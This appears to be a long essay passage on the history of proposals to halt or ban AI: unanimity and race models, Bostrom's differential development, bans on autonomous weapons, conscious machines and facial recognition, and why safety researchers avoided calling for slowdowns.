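An illustrative calculation shows what the unanimity argument depends on. Suppose that *n* actors can each build the forbidden technology, and that each independently has a 1% chance of breaking the ban in a given year. The chance that nobody breaks it that year is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that someone does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Capable actors | Chance of a breach within one year | Within ten years |
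|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 39% |
| 20 | 18% | 87% |
| 200 | 87% | Almost 100% |

If each capable actor is 99% reliable, a ban is close to hopeless with 200 of them but has better than even odds of lasting a decade with five. For a given level of reliability, then, a ban's chances depend on the number of capable actors. Yudkowsky forecasts that this number will rise without limit, from states to factions to lone hackers.

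Enforcement can lower each actor's chance of cheating. If the threat of detection and punishment cut that chance to 0.01% a year, even 200 actors would produce a breach in only 2% of years. This calculation assumes that actors decide independently, which is doubtful. An open breach by one great power would tempt the others to follow, and a credible threat of punishment might deter all of them at once.

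### Bostrom's exception

Bostrom's 2002 paper reached much the same conclusion as Yudkowsky's, but with a condition. He wrote that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to prevent its development. He argued that because the world has many independent powers and little surveillance, a ban would be extremely hard to make watertight, at least for technologies that do not need "rare materials or large manufacturing plants".

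Under that condition, the number of capable actors stays small. Bostrom took it from the contrast between nuclear weapons and nanotechnology, which Joy had also drawn. His example of something no ban could contain was a nanobot that copies itself in the wild, since a single breach could be terminal. He did not say whether AI was more like nuclear weapons or nanotechnology in this respect. A program needs no rare materials, but the chips that run it come from very large plants.

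The premise about commercial potential is also open to question. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* later examined cases in which people had not pursued a valuable technology, and concluded that social attitudes and regulation strongly influence whether people pursue one. For instance, a power company that built a reactor without following safety standards would break the law and ruin its reputation. This supports Brown and Duguid's point that society can slow a profitable technology, but Bostrom worried that a less scrupulous country would go ahead regardless.

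Bostrom was prepared to use force against such a country. In one scenario, a leading laboratory has just built the first general-purpose nanotechnological assembler, the designs for deadly replicators are already on the internet, and defences against them are years away. He wanted a coalition of states to restrict the uses of assemblers, with thorough monitoring, until the defences were ready. The coalition should first try to persuade countries that refused to join, and then threaten or attack them. He considered merely going ahead without adequate regulation an act of aggression, because it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions.

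The scheme was a moratorium with a condition for ending it, an inspectorate and a military guarantee. Bostrom thus thought that a powerful coalition could enforce a temporary halt when the danger was plain and laboratories elsewhere had not yet caught up.

### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" for cases where a ban would fail. He argued that governments and funders should delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. In biology this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while holding back biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology it meant deploying defences first, as Drexler had proposed. This approach needs less international cooperation than a ban, because a policy that delays a weapon or brings forward a vaccine by five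 years achieves something even if other countries ignore it.

Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies that should be developed sooner. He saw nothing to gain by postponing dangers that humanity would "have to face at some point no matter what", and he thought an early superintelligence would reduce other risks. It could advise on policy and, by speeding up nanotechnology, shorten the dangerous interval between the first deadly replicators and the first good defences. He thought that developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Yudkowsky had used the same reasoning in 2001 to argue that Friendly AI was the best challenge to confront first.

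This conclusion holds only if the risk from AI stays about the same whenever AI arrives. Suppose that AI built now would have a 50% chance of ending in disaster, that success would remove all other dangers, and that waiting exposes humanity to a 10% risk from something else. The total risk of waiting is then 10% plus 90% of the AI risk at the end of the wait. Waiting is better if the extra time lowers the AI risk from 50% to below about 44%. If AI and the other threat each carry a 10% risk, no amount of safety research can make waiting worthwhile. People who think AI is much more dangerous than engineered viruses or nanotechnology should therefore be much more willing to delay it than Bostrom was in 2002.

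Bostrom also recommended at the time that people pursue information technology "as vigorously as possible", because it could make them wiser and help them enforce regulation. Yudkowsky thought extra computing power brought AI closer without making it safer. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom moved towards Yudkowsky's view and judged that faster hardware progress was probably undesirable, because it left less time to work out how to control a superintelligence.

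### From a treaty too hard to enforce to the completion conjecture

Between those two works, the Singularity Institute restated the case against a ban in milder terms. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) mentioned Joy's call for global restrictions and replied that a well-designed AI could help eradicate disease and avert nuclear war. These potential benefits, and the advantage AI would give over competitors, would make a restrictive treaty "difficult to enforce", a much weaker claim than that a halt was impossible. They also listed international cooperation as a subject worth studying, as a way to keep the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed from winning an arms race.

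The same paper described AI as mainly a software problem that would need new insight, "not a hardware problem that will fall to Moore's Law". This is hard to reconcile with the 2001 argument that Moore's Law would put AI within the reach of hackers. If insight is the bottleneck, the number of actors able to build AI need not rise with each generation of chips, and it could stay small until somebody published the crucial idea. But a treaty that controlled chips would also achieve less. Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected plenty of hardware to be available when the software arrived, enough for many copies of the AI to run at high speed at once.

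*Superintelligence* called the belief that technology cannot be stopped the "technological completion conjecture." It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture is much weaker than it sounds because it sets no dates, so a fifty-year moratorium is consistent with it.

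Bostrom himself warned against using the conjecture to excuse inaction. He observed that scientists often argue that cutting funding for a risky field is futile because researchers elsewhere will do the work anyway, but seldom argue that increasing their own funding is futile for the same reason. Even if a technology is bound to come, policy can affect when it comes, who develops it and in what circumstances, all of which matter.

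The book also made differential technological development a principle. In an admiring review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) found the principle hard to disagree with but complained that Bostrom gave little insight into which technologies to speed up or slow down, or how. Bostrom also didn't explain how to get competing AI companies to invest in one another, although he thought collaboration between projects was critically important. Under the principle, people were supposed to influence the order of inventions, but Bostrom didn't name anyone who could do it, a fault similar to the one Yudkowsky had found in Joy's "we".

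### A model of the race

If nobody can stop AI, several teams will probably compete to build it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how much safety the competitors would give up. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

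A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*). It rises with the number of teams and with enmity,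 and falls as skill becomes more important.

The other two cases have different formulas. With µ set to 1, the risk of disaster comes out as follows.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

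Adding teams nearly always raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is about 2% with two teams and about 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. The risk is lowest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between teams, merging projects and agreeing to maintain safety standards.

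These results are a problem for anyone who hoped to make AI safer by winning the race. A careful new project is still an extra competitor, and in the first case, with µ and *e* at 1, a fifth team raises the risk from 75% to 80%. In Yudkowsky's defense, the teams in the model differ only in capability, so it cannot represent a project that refuses to cut corners or knows something about safety that the others do not. It also assumes that a team taking every precaution is certain to succeed, though nobody knew how to guarantee that. The model shows how a race erodes safety, but it cannot be used to judge whether a halt is possible, because every team in it has to race.

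### The doubters

The economist Robin Hanson, whose objection Brundage reports, disputed that one AI could overpower everyone else. Hanson saw intelligence as a collection of many useful mental skills, with no single place to improve it, so he could not see how one project could get far ahead of the rest. He was not arguing for a ban, but his view makes a ban easier to imagine. If a single violator gained only a modest lead, the other parties would have time to notice and respond, so the ban would not need to be unanimous.

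The pseudonymous essayist Gwern questioned the other premise, that the number of capable builders must keep growing. In *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), he considered brain emulation, a proposed form of AI that would copy a human brain in software and need enormous computing power. That power requires further progress in chips, which depends on large-scale production in advanced factories. Gwern described the chip industry as extremely centralised and its factories as expensive and vulnerable to states, though not to terrorists. He concluded that governments could delay brain emulation by regulating the factories worldwide.

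This was Bostrom's exception applied to computing. Inspectors would not need to find a hacker in a basement if they could control the plants that made the hacker's chips. The weak point was political, because the countries that made chips would have to give up a lucrative industry, and one that refused could build its own factories. But an advanced factory is hard to build and to hide. Yudkowsky eventually supported controlling chips as well. He and Nate Soares argue in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website of their later book, that governments would have to make sure nobody used AI chips to develop more capable AIs.

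Gwern's idea did not persuade the field at the time. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy included it in their survey *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2014), which reviewed many proposals, including outlawing human-level AI and restricting computer hardware. They took relinquishment more seriously than Yudkowsky had, but they also rejected it. They knew of no case of people permanently giving up a general technology with as many uses as AI, and they saw no theoretical reason to expect success in future. This is a good reason to doubt that humanity would give up AI for ever, but a weaker argument against a halt that lasts only until researchers know how to make AI safe.

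## Proposals to ban particular kinds of AI, and what became of them

Most researchers dismissed a general halt to AI, but others called for bans on autonomous weapons, conscious machines and facial recognition. Sotala and Yampolskiy's objection that people had never permanently given up such a general technology does not apply to a ban on one kind of AI.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person approving each one. In April 2013 a coalition of organisations including Human Rights Watch launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to seek a treaty banning these weapons before armies came to rely on them. Campaigners doubted that software could recognise a soldier trying to surrender, or weigh civilian deaths against military advantage as the laws of war require. They also thought it wrong to let a machine decide to kill someone, however accurate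 it was.

In July 2015, AI researchers added a strategic argument in an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. Thousands of researchers eventually signed it. The signatories predicted that if one major power built autonomous weapons, others would follow. Since the weapons need no rare materials, they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists and warlords. The signatories called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

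Bill Joy's critics had started from much the same premise and concluded that a ban would only disarm the people who obeyed it. But a weapons ban can be useful even if some countries violate it. Syria used chemical weapons after it joined the treaty against them, yet most armies still do without them. An imperfect ban on small armed drones can also be useful because one drone, unlike one superintelligence, cannot kill everyone.

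The American roboticist Ronald Arkin preferred a moratorium to a ban. He argued that machines do not panic or take revenge, and might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers. The United States and Russia have maintained that those laws already cover autonomous weapons. The war in Ukraine gave armies a new reason to want them, because a drone that can finish an attack alone still works after the enemy jams its radio link.

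### Defining control and checking software

Nobody has settled what counts as meaningful human control. Since the 1990s Israel has sold the Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives into any enemy radar it detects. A person picks the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar. Whether this is enough control may depend on the size of the area and how long the drone stays there. Requiring a person to approve every strike does not guarantee meaningful control, since an officer who approves a computer's suggestions every few seconds has no time to check them.

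Governments have favoured definitions that suit them. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves room for weapons that select their own targets. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they were running, and few generals would want such weapons. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross suggested avoiding this problem by banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and limiting where, for how long and against which targets armies could use the rest.

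Verification is harder because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft running different software, which an army could change after inspectors left. Governments are also unlikely to show rivals their targeting code. In 2013, the arms control researcher Jürgen Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed a partial solution. An army would record how its operators controlled each attack, keep the record secret, and give an international agency a short digital fingerprint computed from it. If someone later questioned an attack, the army would hand over the record, and a matching fingerprint would prove that nobody had altered it. This could help investigators examine a suspicious strike, but it would not reveal autonomous software held back for a major war.

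### The UN talks

In 2014 states began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols for different weapons. Its members had set an encouraging precedent in 1995 by banning lasers designed to blind people before armies had made much use of them. However, the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In Yudkowsky's terms, the consensus rule turned a majoritarian strategy into a unanimous one.

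Supporters of a treaty therefore also went to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority but cannot bind anyone. It passed a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023 and another by 166 to 3 a year later, with Russia opposed both times. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and to regulate other autonomous weapons.

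The deadline fell in the same year as a major conference of the convention, held in Geneva in November 2026. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, by Magnus Løvold (2026) of the advocacy group Lex International, describes how the text was weakened. A clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening every operative part was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted the prohibitions.

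States agreed to spend two more years working out an instrument, without settling whether it would be legally binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quoted the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal. Activists told ABC News that armies had already used drones able to strike independently, though so far only in a few places.

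The dispute over definitions does not explain this outcome. Delegates could have begun negotiating without a settled definition and worked one out as they went, but Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate".

Løvold concludes that states wanting a treaty must now seek one outside the convention. A group of governments did this in 1997, when they left the convention's slow talks on landmines and wrote their own treaty, which most countries joined. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and in 2025 five members that border Russia announced that they were leaving. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would probably be even weaker, because those powers are also the main developers of the weapons.

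### Artificial suffering

In *Artificial Suffering*, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks creating them. He wanted to protect such machines from suffering. He uses the term "synthetic phenomenology" for conscious experience in systems that did not arise through biological evolution.

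Metzinger starts from the premise that any being able to suffer matters morally, whatever it is made of. Evolution has already caused one "explosion" of suffering by producing vast numbers of animals that can feel pain. Conscious software could cause a second, perhaps with more minds than there are humans. Scientists have no good theory of consciousness, and none of suffering that applies to computers as well as brains, so nobody can calculate the risk. He concludes that it is unethical to take an incalculable risk of causing so much suffering, possibly irreversibly.

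Experts who take conscious machines seriously find the scale plausible. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed 67 people, most of them specialists in AI, philosophy or related fields, about computer systems with at least a human's capacity to be benefited or harmed. The median respondent put the chance of such a system before 2040 at 40%. If one did appear by then, the median respondent expected these systems to match the combined capacity of a billion humans within five years. But that capacity includes joy as well as suffering, and people who agree to take such a survey may be more likely than most to believe in digital minds.

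The moral step is more contestable. If nobody can calculate the risk of suffering, they can't calculate the chance of happy machines or the benefits of the banned research either. Metzinger still favors a ban because he assumes that preventing suffering is more important than increasing happiness, which many philosophers would dispute. He also gives a practical reason to expect suffering. Pain is an efficient way to teach, so a company might build something like it into its systems if it made them learn faster.

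He sets out four conditions that a system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, have states that it experiences as bad, and be unable to see its self-model as merely a model, so that it cannot distance itself from those states. If engineers block any one of these conditions, the system cannot suffer. His "red line" is deliberately creating even a rudimentary conscious self. The 2050 date is provisional, and he would lift the moratorium earlier or extend it depending on what research into suffering revealed.

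### What the moratorium would cover and what it would stop

Metzinger's moratorium covers anyone who knowingly risks creating consciousness. Tom McClelland, a philosopher at Cambridge, points out in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) that such a rule requires a line between systems that are certainly not conscious and systems that might be. Some experts are confident that today's chatbots belong in the first group, and others are not. The word "knowingly" makes this worse, since a company that refuses to consider whether its models are conscious would have a better defence than one that investigates.

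Read strictly, the proposed ban would cover most of the AI industry. In a later article, *Applied ethics* (2025), Metzinger endorsed an argument by the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long that the chance of some AI system being conscious by 2030 is far above 0.1%, and that even much smaller chances are too large to ignore. Anyone who accepts this argument and trains advanced models is knowingly risking the creation of a conscious system.

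McClelland suggests asking instead whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. Sharks' eyes cannot distinguish colours, so biologists can tell that sharks do not experience colour without knowing whether they are conscious. In the same way, researchers might rule out suffering in a machine without solving the problem of consciousness. This proposal makes one of Metzinger's four conditions the test for the whole ban, which is an improvement because scientists can hope to make progress on it. The test might still not give a usable boundary. Developers train many models with numerical rewards, and a theory of what makes a state good or bad could count nearly all of those models or none of them, depending on how broad it is.

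Another objection is that the moratorium would stop the research that could prevent suffering. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, argue that if scientists learned what consciousness requires, companies could deliberately build useful systems without it. They also warn that consciousness may arise by accident. For example, engineers who designed an AI architecture called Perceiver unintentionally included parts of a "global workspace", the mechanism that one leading theory identifies with consciousness. Banning consciousness research while companies pursue greater capabilities would leave that danger in place. Butlin and Lappas want laboratories to adopt voluntary principles, including a general rule of pausing work on any system they come to believe is conscious. (Lappas is affiliated with Conscium, a company working on AI consciousness, so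 the moratorium would affect his own field of business.)

Metzinger also called for more research on suffering, so the disagreement is over experiments. Butlin and Lappas think researchers will probably have to build systems that might be conscious to learn much about them. Metzinger would forbid building such systems, though he admits that the research he recommends could lead to the first artificial suffering.

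Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, makes a less convincing objection. He accuses Metzinger of a category mistake, like saying that the number two is blue, for assuming that imaginary machines would suffer as real animals do. But Metzinger writes that machine suffering could be completely unlike ours, and that a self-conscious being might not suffer at all. His argument requires only that machines might suffer. If people could never reason from existing things to future ones, they could not take precautions against any new technology.

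No government has adopted the moratorium Metzinger demanded, and *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) argues that profit-driven companies will not stop on their own when the research offers them an advantage. Metzinger did not repeat the demand in *Applied ethics*. By then he thought the most immediate risk was that people would wrongly believe machines were conscious, and he suggested banning chatbots from calling themselves "I".

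### Facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photograph or video with a database of known faces. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other agencies from using it. Oakland followed that summer and Boston in 2020. Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

Campaigners against facial recognition made two arguments. The first was that the software made more mistakes with some groups than with others. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs for a related task, guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program was wrong about 35% of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong about more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after a faulty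 match. The second argument was that even if the errors were fixed, the software would be more dangerous, because it would let the police track everyone who attended a protest or visited a clinic. Police forces replied that the technology helped them find suspects and missing people.

Some companies also restricted facial recognition after a policeman murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020. IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its software, which it later extended indefinitely, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police until Congress passed a law regulating it. These promises had limited effect because specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI continued to sell to the police.

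In September 2021 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Michelle Bachelet, asked for a moratorium on selling and using any AI system that seriously threatened human rights, until adequate safeguards existed. She also wanted governments to ban any use that could not comply with human rights law. Her office has no power to enforce either request.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned certain AI practices since February 2025. It prohibits building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. Employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also bans "social scoring", certain kinds of manipulation, and predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of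 its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The prohibition on police facial recognition is narrower than campaigners wanted. It covers only live identification in public places, which governments may still authorise for purposes such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. Police may search recorded footage under looser conditions. Some American bans have also weakened. New Orleans passed one in 2020 and partly reversed it in 2022 amid worries about violent crime. City bans do not apply to federal agencies.

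### Why the results differed

| | Clear object? | Authority willing to enforce it? | Affected people campaigning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Partly, since states dispute what counts as control | Most states would accept a treaty, but the leading military powers resist | Some, though future victims do not know who they are |
| Artificial suffering | No | None | None, since the beings in question may not exist |
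| Facial recognition | Yes, for a named use by a named body | Some cities and the EU | Yes, including people whom police had wrongly arrested |

Bans on facial recognition did best on all three counts. They also had an advantage that the table leaves out, which is that San Francisco could protect its residents even if no other city passed a ban. Its police gave up a useful tool, but they were not competing with police elsewhere. An army that gives up autonomous weapons, however, may have to fight one that has not. Metzinger's moratorium falls somewhere between these cases. Any country that kept it would prevent some suffering, but its companies might lose business to rivals abroad.

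### Why few supporters went further

Many of the researchers who signed the 2015 letter were building AI themselves and wanted to continue. They compared themselves with the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons. They wanted a weapons ban partly to protect AI research in general, because they worried that killer robots would turn the public against AI and deprive society of its benefits. Diplomats had a similar concern, and in 2019 the members of the weapons convention agreed that their work should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.

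The opponents of facial recognition were mostly civil rights groups concerned about the power of police and companies over ordinary people. Limiting the training of more capable models would not have removed any cameras from the streets. Many of these groups also saw talk of superintelligence as a distraction from harms that were already happening.

Each of these bans, except Metzinger's, prohibits a certain use of AI and leaves the underlying technology legal. This works when the harm comes from the use. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared a system that would be dangerous whatever its owners used it for, and to prevent that, a law would have to restrict which systems people may build. The EU's list does not prohibit any system for being too capable.

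Metzinger's moratorium would restrict what people build, and he connected it with wider dangers. From 2018 to 2020 he served on the expert group that advised the European Commission on AI ethics. He writes that the group deliberately removed both artificial suffering and runaway superintelligence from its final reports, mainly because industry lobbyists thought any serious discussion of long-term risks would spoil their marketing.

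## Why AI safety researchers avoided calling for a slowdown, 2015–2022

From about 2015, working on AI risk became a profession. By 2022, two of its largest research teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, which were among the companies doing most to advance AI. Many safety researchers believed that superintelligence might kill everyone, yet hardly any publicly asked these companies to slow down. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had already argued that a halt was impossible. Safety researchers now had further reasons for keeping quiet, most of which came from their closeness to the companies.

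### Evidence for a taboo

Most of the evidence comes from people who wanted to discuss a slowdown and felt that others did not. Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, had talked about AI risk with people in the field for years. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) reported that they had "dismissed and ignored" strategies for actively slowing AI, though many agreed that nobody should speed it up. She endorsed the word "quasi-taboo", which came from a pseudonymous writer called lc, who had argued in April 2022 that anyone pessimistic about alignment should try to persuade DeepMind researchers to stop. lc knew of no earlier post on the subject on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's debate took place. Someone who posted the question *Slowing down AI progress?* on a related forum that year had found only one recent blog post on the topic.

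*Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, another post from 2022, has a comment that its author added a year later. The author recalled that most people at the time of the post thought slowing AI was impossible or undesirable, for some good reasons and many that "in hindsight looked pretty dumb".

Others remembered the period differently. One person who replied to lc had been discussing the idea for five years and denied that it was taboo. Another withdrew the word "taboo" but still reported "weird resistance". Andrew Critch, a researcher who had left Yudkowsky's institute for academia, said it had felt fraught even to suggest that outsiders might understand the risk and be worth cooperating with. A reader objected that the whole field of AI governance was founded on that idea.

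Documents from the period suggest that AI safety researchers avoided calling for a slowdown, rather than being forbidden to. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. In 2017 its Asilomar AI Principles included a call for developers to cooperate so that competition would not erode safety standards. Neither document included a call to build AI more slowly. In 2015 Nick Beckstead, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which became a major funder of AI safety work, concluded that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to extreme risks. Like Bostrom in 2002, he reasoned that advanced AI might help with other extreme risks.

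Some evidence points the other way, since a leading company could publicly discuss dropping out of a race. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. AGI means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But the promise would not have slowed the leader, which would have gained OpenAI's help, and OpenAI would have judged for itself whether a rival qualified. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, went further, saying that as superintelligence came closer, the best course might be to pause improvements and have the world's best mathematicians analyse the systems.

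Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) was bolder than either. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If the urn contains one, he argued, humanity might survive only with extremely effective policing of individuals and strong global governance. He described a system in which everyone wears a device that continuously records what they do. Researchers could discuss such a system in print, so the field had no general rule against extreme proposals. However, Bostrom was mainly concerned with weapons that small groups could use. He considered halting all technological development unrealistic, and he did not call for slower AI.

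The disagreement was partly over what counted as slowing down AI. Grace included anything from shifting money between research topics to halting a category of work. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI, replied that some of the measures on her list were already happening, but he agreed that few people were working to reduce how fast AI capabilities improved. Safety researchers discussed avoiding acceleration and pausing at some later date, but they hardly discussed slowing down right away.

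### The reasons people gave

The most common fear was that calling for a slowdown would antagonize AI researchers. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, who expected a campaign for regulation to fail because everybody likes science, jobs and cures. He thought it would also lead AI researchers to see safety researchers as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Since AI researchers would have to apply any safety method, their goodwill seemed more valuable than a campaign that was likely to fail.

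One of lc's readers had argued for years that safety advocates should not call for bans until they had convinced the AI industry's own engineers, who were the acknowledged experts. The reader compared AI with fossil fuels, where governments struggle to limit emissions even though nearly all climate scientists, who are independent of the industry, agree about the harm. The reader changed their mind partly because they had come to expect AGI by around 2030 instead of 2040. Persuading the industry first would take time, and many people who kept postponing the call for a slowdown had not said when the right time would be.

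The fear of alienating researchers could be partly tested, and lc had tried this on a small scale. lc joined the online chat of EleutherAI, a volunteer group that published large language models, and argued politely for about an hour that its work was hastening a disaster. Many members turned out to be worried about AI risk already. Some admitted that they had published a technical result they should have kept back, and the group later did more alignment research, though lc could not say whether the conversation had caused this. In line with Byrnes's side of the argument, other readers warned that the same approach might go badly at DeepMind, where fewer researchers shared these worries.

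Some people also feared publicity. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field that tried to work as quietly as possible, in case public attention started a race to superintelligence. This fear had some basis, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. But a warning that reaches only technologists and investors may be more likely to lead to new companies than one that also reaches voters and regulators.

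Yudkowsky objected that holding back would be futile. In *AGI Ruin*, he argued in 2022 that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others could too. If the powerful developers all held back, they would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stopped everywhere. He expected that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. This is a reason to think a voluntary pause by two companies would be short, but it has little bearing on a law that also binds Facebook.

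### Scott Alexander's case against breaking with the companies

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Astral Codex Ten was read by many safety researchers, set out these arguments most fully in "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" in August 2022. In the opening section, "The Broader Fossil Fuel Community", he imagined that oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one happy community and went to the same parties, and he wrote that AI safety worked the same way.

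Safety advocates had helped create AI companies. Shane Legg wrote a doctoral thesis on superintelligence before cofounding DeepMind. OpenAI's founders presented it as a way to keep AI from harming humanity. Some of its safety researchers then left to start Anthropic, which raised $580 million, mostly from people in movements closely tied to AI safety. Safety advocates who campaigned against AI companies would therefore have been opposing friends, former colleagues and investments.

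Alexander argued mainly that a campaign would hurt only the companies that could be shamed, which in 2022 he thought were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders slowed down or their staff quit, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook, whose chief executive had called warnings of extinction irresponsible. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044. Regulation would add a third possibility, China reaching it in 2048, because American law does not bind China.

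The answer depends on the dates, which were invented. Alexander acknowledged that if the choice were between 2030 and 2060, thirty years of alignment research might produce methods so good that even sceptics would use them. The comparison also assumes that a sympathetic company could do something useful. He expected OpenAI to try "whatever half-baked alignment measures" existed by 2040, but if none of them worked, it would not matter much which company was ahead.

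He considered several ways to slow all AI developers at once. Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops and America's on nuclear power had largely stopped those industries, so clumsy rules could be effective. Safety advocates could join a coalition with trade unions, civil libertarians and conservatives who distrusted technology. They could back data ownership rules that would make training data harder to obtain, or regulations that let only three large companies research AGI, and only very slowly. An agreement with China sounded very hard to him, but when he said so to people working on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than alignment, and he conceded the point.

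Even so, Scott Alexander judged the argument for turning against the companies "pretty slim" on Astral Codex Ten. The companies paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and they might cooperate on rules about publishing dangerous results. Most future safety researchers would also come from the wider AI field, whose researchers like AI research. But access has value only if someone eventually uses it to prevent something. When Alexander asked policy specialists what the plan was, they told him that somebody else was working on it, or that it might be secret.

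Readers cited the post as an argument against slowing AI, and in March 2023 he asked them to stop. "I'm not against it," he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268*, explaining that he had meant to describe the state of the discussion and move it on to specifics. The misreading was understandable, because he had spent several paragraphs on the benefits of the alliance and two sentences on the case for ending it.

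A reply with the same heading, AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, offered a less strategic explanation. It argued that safety researchers and the people building AI both wanted a technological utopia, thought AGI was the best tool for reaching it, and differed mainly over how hard alignment would be. That explanation fits Yudkowsky's early writing, in which he wanted superintelligence soon. The reply compared safety researchers to people who want cleaner coal, whereas most environmentalists want a different source of energy. It called for more people who cared about long-term progress but doubted that it required AGI, and who might, for example, work on disease directly. Grace also suspected personal motives, since a delay that would do almost no harm to future generations might deprive people alive now of their chance at a vastly longer life.

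### Grace's reply

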